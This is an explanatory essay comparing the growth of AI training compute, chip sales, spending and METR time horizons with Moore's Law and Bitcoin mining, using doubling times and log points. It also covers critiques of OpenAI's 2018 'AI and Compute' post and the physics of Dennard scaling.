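# Comparing the Speed of AI Progress with Moore's Law, Bitcoin Mining and Other Technology Trends

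## Moore's Law, Bitcoin mining and AI progress: the basic ideas

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, at the lowest cost per transistor, doubles about every two years. It described the semiconductor industry for roughly half a century, and people commonly use it to judge how fast other technologies improve. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often say that AI improves several times faster than Moore's Law. Others compare the AI industry to Bitcoin mining, which also fills warehouses with specialised chips and has also grown very quickly in total computing power. These comparisons can be useful, but they are easy to get wrong because "AI progress" covers several quantities that grow at different rates, and because the same growth rate can look huge or modest depending on how the writer expresses it.

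### Chips, mining and AI models

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip (or integrated circuit) is a piece of semiconductor material with many transistors wired into circuits. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast based on just five data points. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, each point gave the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. (Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until defects ruin too many chips.) That number doubled every 12 months, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. That year he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is the version people quote now. The law is therefore about the number of components that minimises the cost of each one, and it relates to speed only indirectly.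 For decades smaller transistors also made chips faster and more efficient, by a factor of millions according to *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *AI Chips* also describes the law as slowing.

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bookkeeper, so its users need another way to agree on the order of transactions. They use proof of work, in which computers compete to solve a guessing puzzle that takes a lot of computation, and the winner adds the next block of transactions. Buterin (2014) describes the steps in *On Mining*. A miner bundles recent transactions into a block, attaches an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid and the miner collects the block reward, which was 25 bitcoins at the time. Otherwise the miner changes the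 number and guesses again, because there is no shortcut. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, made by one machine or by the whole network. Serious miners use an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip designed for a single task, in this case computing Bitcoin's hash function.

Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment moves the target so that the network keeps finding a block about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. If every miner doubles their hash rate, the network finds no extra blocks and each miner's share stays the same. In Buterin's example, a machine makes one trillion of the network's 100,000 trillion guesses per second, so it has a one in 100,000 chance of winning each block. The network's hash rate was then doubling every three months, which kept shrinking those odds, and he put the chance that the machine would ever win a block at about 16 percent.

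An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training is the process of adjusting them by working through examples. Training compute is the total number of operations needed to train one model. OpenAI's blog post *AI and Compute* (2018) calculates this total for ResNet, a small image-recognition model. One pass over one image takes 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step counts as two operations, learning from the image triples the work, and the developers ran 1.2 million images through the model 128 times, which gives a total of about 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also titled *AI and Compute*, estimated that a standard laptop would need several thousand years to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator.

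Developers get around this by splitting the arithmetic among thousands of processors that work at the same time. An AI chip is a processor for such work. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* distinguishes graphics processors (GPUs), which handle parallel mathematics in general, from ASICs such as Google's TPU, which suit a narrower set of operations. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but models produce so many answers that OpenAI wrote in 2018 that inference already took up most of neural networks' computing. Installed compute, the combined capacity of all AI chips in use at a given time, has to cover both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

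Two more terms connect spending to results. Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

### Measuring exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same number in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double, and the annual growth factor is the number by which it multiplies in a year. Log points are the natural logarithm of a growth factor. With the doubling time T in months:

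annual growth factor = 2<sup>12/T</sup>

log points per year = 0.693 × 12/T

The quantity 12/T is the number of doublings in a year, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A doubling time of 24 months means half a doubling a year, which gives a factor of 2^(1/2) = 1.41, or 41 percent growth, and 0.693/2 = 0.35 log points. A doubling time of 12 months means one doubling a year, which gives a factor of 2 and 0.69 log points. A doubling time of 4 months means three doublings a year, which gives a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and 2.08 log points.

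| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | Log points per year | Growth over two years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 0.35 | 2 | 32 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.69 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 4 months | 8 | 2.08 | 64 | about 1.07 billion |

To convert an annual growth factor back to a doubling time, we divide its natural logarithm by 0.693 to get doublings per year, then divide 12 by the result to get months. For example, Epoch AI reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, which gives 2.32 doublings a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months, matching Epoch's own conversion. Epoch also gives the rate as 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year, which can be converted to log points by multiplying by 2.303.

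Dividing the growth factor of the 4-month trend by that of the 24-month trend gives no stable measure of how much faster the first one is, because the ratio depends on the time window. It is 1.16 over one month, 5.7 over a year, 32 over two years, and more than 33 million over ten years. Comparing percentages has the same problem. Growth of 700 percent a year against 41 percent suggests "17 times faster", but that figure applies only to a one-year window.

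The ratio of log points is six over a month, a year or a decade, because log points accumulate in proportion to time. This means the fast trend achieves in one year what the slow trend achieves in six. For example, eightfold growth takes three doublings, which take one year at the faster pace and six years at the slower. Dividing the longer doubling time by the shorter (24/4) gives the same ratio without logarithms.

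Log points are also convenient because when one quantity is the product of two others, its growth in log points is the sum of theirs. The compute that goes into a model is roughly the money spent on it times the computation each dollar buys, so an analyst who knows two of the three growth rates can find the third by adding or subtracting.

### "AI and Compute" and the replies

The habit of measuring AI against Moore's Law comes in large part from a May 2018 OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of prominent systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. They reported a 300,000-fold rise, with a doubling time of 3.4 months, and noted that a two-year doubling time, as in Moore's Law, would have produced only a 7-fold rise. The contrast between 300,000 and 7 is very dramatic, but it compares growth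 factors. Measured in log points, the AI trend was about seven times as fast (24 months / 3.4 months).

The post's doubling time for Moore's Law has changed. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves an earlier wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's Law. Those figures make AI about five times faster. Nearly all of the difference between five and seven times comes from the figure used for Moore's Law.

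The estimates behind the trend were rough but reasonably careful. Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, usually 33 percent. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10 percent. They aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three. Since a 300,000-fold rise contains 18 doublings, a threefold error at one end would shift the doubling time by only about 0.3 months. The selection of systems is a bigger worry, as there were only 15. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better hardware, but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and to a willingness to pay for them.

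*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) started from that admission. Compute for the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from higher spending. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and supposed that the US government might at most spend 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. The trend would reach that limit in five to six years. A company with $20 billion to spend could keep up for about four years. Even hardware that became 1,000 times cheaper than expected would extend the trend by only three or four years. In a footnote, Carey confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the estimate for the government to roughly 4.5 to 5.5 years, which if anything strengthens the argument.

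Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022. They found that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months and prices stayed constant, a single training run would cost more than the whole of US GDP by June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027. The delay is only eleven months because falling prices offset just 0.35 log points of the 2.45 by which compute grows each year.

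Another objection was that the growth in computing power could be read in the opposite way. OpenAI had presented it as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel pointed out that if computing power had been rising faster than people thought, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the progress was also less sustainable. Observers of drug research draw a similarly pessimistic conclusion when budgets soar without a matching rise in discoveries. Which reading is right depends mainly on whether there is a threshold, perhaps the computing power of a human brain, beyond which AI systems become far more capable. If there is, faster growth means reaching it sooner, even if returns so far have been poor. Garfinkel thought an argument of this type was possible, but that it would be very hard to make all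 of its steps convincing.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a larger dataset of 123 milestone systems and found doubling times longer than 3.4 months. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's Law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary models. From late 2015, a separate group of very large models, including AlphaGo, used roughly a hundred or more times as much compute as the rest, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months. A single line from the small models of 2012 to AlphaGo Zero rises more steeply than the trend in either group, which is largely how Sevilla and colleagues explain the 3.4-month figure. Compared with a 24-month Moore's Law, their estimates make AI 4.2 times as fast for ordinary models and 2.4 times as fast for the largest. The 9.9-month estimate behind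 the second ratio is less reliable because it is based on only 16 models, with an uncertainty range of 7.7 to 17.1 months, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that the two groups are distinct.

The critics were right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. An earlier count cited by Sevilla and colleagues found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied several hundred times as much. But compute has still grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Garfinkel's expectation that capabilities would slow down fairly promptly seems to have held up less well. Epoch's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

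### What a comparison has to settle

Training compute, installed compute, price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and time horizon are all used as measures of AI progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. None of these measures is a count of transistors, as in Moore's Law, or of guesses at a hash puzzle, as in Bitcoin mining.

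Doubling times depend on the period measured. For AI, a trend line from 2012 to 2017 gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, while one from 2010 to 2022 gave 5.7 months. Moore himself first used 12 months and later 24.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides the growth in AI compute between Moore's Law and higher spending. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. If Moore's Law accounts for a factor of 2, spending must account for the remaining factor of 8, or three quarters of the growth in log points. This split is accurate only if Moore's Law tracks how much compute a dollar of AI hardware buys, but it shows that much of what looks like a technology trend can be growth in spending.

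A past growth rate helps predict fairly directly the size of next year's largest training run, provided that someone will pay for it. To predict when AI will be able to do a particular job, a forecaster also needs to know how compute relates to capability, which is where OpenAI and Garfinkel disagreed.

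## Choosing measures that can be compared

A fair comparison is between two chips, two prices or two industry totals. Measures of semiconductors, Bitcoin mining and AI fall into five kinds, and the most misleading comparisons use numbers of two different kinds.

### Five kinds of measure

**Device measures** describe what one machine can do, such as the operations per second of an AI chip or the hash rate of a mining machine. Moore's Law uses a device measure, the number of transistors on one chip, but it also involves cost because Moore's condition was that each transistor be as cheap as possible.

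**Unit costs** measure the price of a given amount of performance. The usual unit cost for AI hardware is price-performance. Another is the price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance.

**Totals** describe how much computing exists or how much somebody uses. Installed compute and the hash rate of the whole Bitcoin network are both totals. They depend on the number of machines as well as the power of each one, so they can grow even if the machines don't improve. For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* has figures for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the computing power of its shipments doubled. The average chip therefore became about 21 percent more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21), and the rest of the growth came from shipping more chips.

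Like installed compute and hash rate, training compute is a total, but it counts the operations in a whole training run rather than the operations or guesses per second. A developer can therefore raise it by running the same chips for longer.

**Spending** is measured in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

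**Results** describe what the finished system can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures time horizon. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to a 2026 New York Times profile that The Indian Express republished, METR hired expert software developers to do tasks such as debugging code, setting up servers and training small AI models, recorded how long they took, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. Bitcoin mining has no comparable result that could grow, because the difficulty adjustment keeps the rate of new blocks steady.

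The table below has the latest growth estimates for the main AI series. The METR figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026.

| Kind | Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Log points per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Speed of chips in large training runs, since 2018 | 1.41× | 24 months | 0.34 | Epoch AI |
| Unit cost | Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
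| Total | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.92 | Epoch AI |
| Total | Installed compute, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | 1.19 | Epoch AI |
| Total | Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.61 | Epoch AI |
| Spending | Training cost | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 1.25 | Epoch AI |
| Result | ECI, since September 2024 | +14 points | none | none | Epoch AI |
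| Result | 50 percent time horizon, since 2019 | 3.6× | 196 days | 1.29 | METR |
| Result | 50 percent time horizon, since 2024 | 17× | 89 days | 2.84 | METR |

Chip speed is the measure in this table most comparable to Moore's Law, and it has doubled at the same pace, about every 24 months. Everything that doubles much faster is a total, a sum of money or a measure of results.

### Training compute against transistor counts

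Training compute rises when developers spend more money, but buying more chips does not increase the number of transistors on each one. The most common mistake is to overlook this difference when comparing their growth rates. Training compute doubles in five or six months and transistor counts double in two years, but it doesn't follow that AI technology improves four or five times as fast as chips did.

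*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling times of various measures of AI performance, research and investment on one chart with Moore's Law, and concludes that AI's growth is "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement". Investment in a young industry can easily double in less than two years, but this is weak evidence of how fast its technology improves. The fair comparison for AI investment would be investment in chip factories during an early semiconductor boom.

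In a November 2019 addendum to its post, OpenAI found that training compute had grown at about the pace of Moore's Law before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues later found much the same for the years before 2010. We would expect this if budgets were roughly flat, because the amount of computation a fixed budget could buy grew at about the same pace. Training compute began to grow faster than Moore's Law once deep learning gave developers a reason to spend much more.

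We can separate the two effects with a simple equation:

growth of training compute = growth of spending × growth of price-performance

According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year as it did the year before, training compute should grow 3.5 × 1.4 = 4.9-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch measures. In log points, higher spending contributes 1.25 and cheaper computation 0.34, so spending accounts for 79 percent of the growth.

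The figure of 1.4 is fairly reliable. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, with a 90 percent range of 1.36 to 1.66. Multiplying 3.5 by any number in that range gives growth of 4.8- to 5.8-fold, which is within Epoch AI's 90 percent range of four- to sixfold for training compute.

The 3.5 is less certain, because Epoch reports it without a range and other estimates are lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, used annual growth of 2.5-fold for investment in computing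 hardware over the past decade and 1.5-fold for price-performance. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different periods. More recently, Epoch AI has estimated that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, which is consistent with 3.5, though this spending covers more than training.

| Source of the spending estimate | Growth of spending | Growth of price-performance | Implied growth of training compute | Spending's share in log points |
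|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 3.5× | 1.4× | 4.9× | 79% |
| Cottier and Rahman | 2.8× | 1.4× | 4.0× | 76% |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2.4× | 1.4× | 3.4× | 72% |
| Genewein and colleagues | 2.5× | 1.5× | 3.8× | 69% |

The implied growth of training compute varies a lot, but spending's share of it stays between 69 and 79 percent. We can therefore be reasonably confident that most of the growth comes from spending, even though we are unsure how fast spending is growing. The close match between 4.9 and 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers often estimate the cost of a training run from the number of chips and the running time, which also go into estimates of its compute.

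Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute without using prices. Training compute is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the training time, ignoring how fully developers use their chips. Since 2018, chip speed has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Together these give 3.6-fold annual growth, somewhat below the 4.17-fold that Epoch measured directly, because some models' records lack one or more of the three numbers. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth, more chips for two fifths and longer training for a third.

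This split also provides a check on the cost estimates. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year and the length of runs grew 1.53-fold, so chip-hours grew about 2.6-fold. Newer chips cost more each, so spending probably grew faster than that. If so, the estimate of 2.4-fold growth in cost looks a little low, although the upper part of its range still fits.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimated the combined power of computing equipment from official US investment statistics and found that its growth came almost entirely from falling prices rather than higher spending. Their total covers the whole computing sector, where investment rose much more slowly than spending on leading AI models. The sector's spending was also shifting towards AI, with Nvidia's revenue rising from the equivalent of 3 percent of US investment in computer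 equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

Some writers also count better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and call the total effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Effective compute is useful for studying what developers can do with their resources, but it is even less comparable with Moore's Law than training compute is, because better hardware accounts for only about a sixth of its growth in log points.

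### How fast installed compute grows

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that they can be added up. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100 (8-bit is a low-precision number format common in AI). A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100s. The count includes chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on, and it does not subtract retired chips. Most of the estimates have a 90 percent range whose upper end is about twice its lower end. These errors affect the estimated size of the stock more than its growth rate, since a count that is always 50 percent too high still gives the right growth rate.

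Installed compute has grown 3.3-fold a year and training compute fivefold. Longer training runs could explain the whole difference. If training time still grows 1.53-fold a year, the computing power that a run uses at any moment needs to grow only 5/1.53 = 3.3-fold. Training time cannot keep growing at this rate for long, because a three-month run would become a two-year run after five years. A developer can also increase its compute faster than the total grows by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025.

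The stock of chips and the sales of new ones also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. Growth in installed compute should therefore slow from 3.3-fold towards 2.5-fold a year unless sales growth speeds up again. A forecast that extends the 3.3-fold rate depends on a surge in sales similar to the one in 2023. Epoch sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

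### The period behind a trend line

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the same series: about 196 days for a trend line fitted to all the data since 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023, and 89 days for one starting in 2024. Compared with a two-year Moore's Law, time horizon doubles 3.7, 5.6 or 8.2 times as fast. Over the next two years, the longest window implies 13-fold growth and the shortest nearly 300-fold.

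Both windows have drawbacks. If the pace changed in 2024, including older data will make the current trend look too slow. But the shorter window uses fewer models and depends more on the newest measurements, which are the hardest to make. METR corrected its method in March 2026, lowering recent values by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time only slightly.

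The starting year can also affect whether AI chips match Moore's Law or beat it. Epoch AI found that chip speed grew 1.4-fold a year in data from 2018 onwards, doubling about every 24 months, which matches Moore's Law. Including data from 2017 raised the growth rate to 1.6-fold a year and shortened the doubling time to about 18 months.

Growth in installed compute is harder to interpret because the two estimates cover different companies and different years. Epoch AI reports that installed compute has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019 for Nvidia's chips alone, compared with 3.3-fold a year since 2022 for chips from all the major designers. We can't tell from these two numbers how much of the gap comes from the later start and how much from including the other companies.

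Training compute has been steadier. Epoch AI looked separately at notable models, frontier models (the most compute-intensive of their time), top language models and the top models within leading companies, and found that training compute had recently grown four- to fivefold a year in each group. The latest part of this trend is less certain. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

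### Fifty percent or eighty percent

A time horizon also depends on how often the model has to succeed. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. Success half the time means odds of one to one, and success 80 percent of the time means odds of four to one. Raising the odds from one to one to four to one takes two halvings of task length, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours would have an 80 percent horizon of one hour.

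If this relationship stays the same from one model to the next, the two horizons double at the same rate, and the choice of threshold affects only when AI reaches a given task length. With a doubling time of seven months, the 80 percent horizon would take 14 months longer than the 50 percent horizon to reach four hours. The rates would differ if newer models became more reliable on short tasks without getting much better at long ones, or the reverse.

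Over the long run, the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons appear to have grown at similar rates. O'Neill and colleagues fitted a curve to 80 percent horizons from 2019 to 2025 and got a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's 196 days for the 50 percent horizon. The choice of threshold therefore matters little for a comparison with Moore's Law, but it matters much more for a claim about what AI can do now, because few employers would give a four-hour job to a system that fails at it half the time.

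### Scales that cannot double

Doubling makes sense only on a scale where zero means none of what is being measured. Dollars, transistors, operations and minutes meet this condition. Index points do not, and neither do degrees Celsius, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Suppose the best model has an ECI score of 150 and its successor scores 164 a year later. The gain would appear to be 9 percent. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same improvement would be from 50 to 64, or 28 percent.

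We can still compare slopes on the same index, as Epoch does for models with and without reasoning. But we can't convert 14 points a year into a doubling time and compare it with Moore's Law. A straight line on the index also doesn't mean that AI progress is slower than exponential, because each additional point could represent the same percentage increase in some underlying ability.

Benchmark percentages also have a ceiling, so a score that doubles from 45 to 90 percent can't double again. A rise from 98 to 99 percent increases correct answers by about 1 percent but halves the errors, so an analyst can make the same improvement look trivial or very large.

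Douglas and Verstyuk tried to avoid the ceiling with an index that keeps adding new benchmarks. It doubles every two and a half to three years, but part of its growth reflects the number of tests researchers publish. They also counted AI papers and patents, which double only about every ten years. In their model, output depends on computing power with an exponent of 0.2 and on the number of researchers with an exponent of 0.8. Computing power that doubles every two years would therefore, on its own, double output only every ten years. AI progress is five times slower than Moore's Law if we count papers, and almost five times faster if we count training compute.

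It is better to fix the result and measure the resources needed to reach it. O'Neill and colleagues do this in one part of their chart, where the smallest model able to solve a difficult technical challenge halves in size every three months. Model size has a true zero, so the halving is meaningful.

Time horizon has a true zero too, but it measures the length of tasks, and a system that can handle tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as capable. A builder who can manage a three-month project may differ from one who can manage a one-month project in only one or two skills, such as planning. With a seven-month doubling time, task length triples in a year. O'Neill and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years.

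### Is time horizon a Moore's Law for AI agents?

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by itself, sometimes for hours. People who describe METR's trend as a Moore's Law for agents have a reasonable case. Time horizon has a natural unit, lets us compare very different models on one chart, and reflects something users care about, which is how much work they can hand over before the agent gets stuck. The points also fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the New York Times that her team had not expected such a clear trend. AI companies now compete for higher scores, which may help keep the trend going but may also encourage them to train their models on tasks that resemble METR's.

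The main argument against the comparison is that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research. Unlike a transistor count, which is a physical fact about a chip, a time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose and which people it timed. In January 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Witkin called the evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless" because of its methodological problems. O'Neill and colleagues, who extend the trend to 2030, accept that it may not apply to real-world tasks.

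METR's own research gives some support to the doubts about real-world work. In a randomised trial published in 2025, software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. In a 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20 percent faster. These results do not contradict the time-horizon trend, because they measure people working with AI tools rather than agents working alone. But they suggest that a doubling of time horizon brings a much smaller gain in everyday productivity.

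The phrase "Moore's Law for AI agents" seems a fair description of a regular trend on one set of tasks. It is misleading if people take it to mean that AI in general doubles in ability every few months, or that the trend has a record comparable to the half-century record of Moore's Law.

Time horizons are also hard to measure for the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated in May 2026, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Until METR has enough longer tasks, higher scores from newer models or a flat stretch on the chart will be only weak evidence of whether the trend is continuing.

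## What Moore's Law measured and what kept it going

Moore's Law depended on chip makers finding new ways to produce each doubling, and their research effort doubled about every ten years. The law's meaning also changed as people came to count the transistors on the most advanced chips and paid less attention to Moore's condition about cost.

### Components at minimum cost

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and to 65,000 in 1975.

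The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component rose because manufacturing improved. Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that this number was about ten in 1962, because yields (the share of chips that work) fell sharply for more complex chips.

His forecasts do not quite fit a doubling every year. Starting from 50, annual doubling gives 1,600 components after five years and 51,200 after ten. But Moore did not expect great precision, and according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he later explained that he just wanted to convey that the technology had a future. He did check that the forecast was physically possible. Engineers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to yields of 100 percent.

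By 1975 Moore was plotting something slightly different, the number of components on complex chips against the year they came out. Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". This condition is weaker than the 1965 paper's, which required the cost of each component to keep falling. A chip maker can keep doubling the number of transistors after they stop getting cheaper, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether Moore's Law has ended because they define it differently.

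### Why Moore lengthened the doubling time

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained why the number of components on the most complex chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Growth factor | Log points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 3.0 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 3.5 | 31% |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 4.6 | 42% |
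| All three | about 65,000 | 11.1 | 100% |

Cleverness had contributed the most, as engineers learned to waste less of the chip's surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components. But they could not use more than the whole surface, and Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer at the old rates, but with less left to gain from cleverness, he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

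His own figures support the new rate. Larger chips and finer lines together gave 640-fold growth in 16 years, which is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. Extending the trend from 1959 to 1975 would have predicted 1,024-fold growth over the following ten years, compared with 32-fold at a two-year doubling time. Moore foresaw the slowdown because he had broken the trend into parts and asked which could continue.

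### How smaller transistors became faster

Chip makers draw circuits by photolithography. They shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then etch the pattern into the surface and repeat the process for the next layer. Finer lines generally require light of a shorter wavelength. Line widths shrank from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to about 5 in 1975. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit in the space of one.

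Packing transistors more tightly would eventually melt a chip if each one kept producing the same heat. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to avoid this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon below. Dennard and colleagues divided the voltages and every dimension, including the insulator's thickness, by the same number, κ (kappa). They also raised the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. Because the electric field is voltage divided by distance, it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one.

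The other relations follow from this:

- Current falls by a factor of κ.
- Capacitance, the charge that a circuit has to move for each volt, also falls by κ.
- Switching time is capacitance × voltage / current, so it falls by κ and the transistor can run κ times as fast.
- Power is voltage × current, so the power of each transistor falls by κ².
- Area also falls by κ², so power per unit area stays constant.

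If κ is 2, a chip of the same size holds four times as many transistors, and each runs twice as fast. The chip can therefore perform eight times as many switching operations per second without using more power or giving off more heat.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors with a κ of 5, which shortened the current-carrying channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. After they adjusted the voltage and current scales by a factor of five, the measurements for the two sizes agreed closely, although they thought the exactness of the match was partly luck. They also noticed that shrinking a circuit speeds up its transistors but not the signals in the wires between them, because thinner wires have more resistance.

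*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) argues that Dennard's scaling rules were necessary for Moore's Law to last for decades but not sufficient. The rules gave engineers targets, but someone still had to make the smaller transistors. *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes the rules as a roadmap for the industry, which introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and later every two years.

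### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Leakage current does not follow Dennard's rules. A little current leaks through a transistor even when the voltage is below the threshold, and how quickly this leakage falls as the voltage drops depends on temperature rather than the transistor's size. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast, and this increases leakage exponentially. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which cutting leakage a hundredfold requires raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts. At that rate, halving a threshold of 0.4 volts would increase leakage about 300-fold.

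The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes per second. The table applies the formula to transistors half the size, first under Dennard's rules and then with the voltage unchanged.

| Change when κ = 2 | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, clock speed doubled | Fixed voltage, same clock speed |
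|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| Voltage | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switching operation | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Power per transistor | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 4× | 2× |

With the voltage fixed, a chip gets twice as hot even at the same clock speed. Designers then have to leave some transistors idle, run them more slowly or find better ways to use them.

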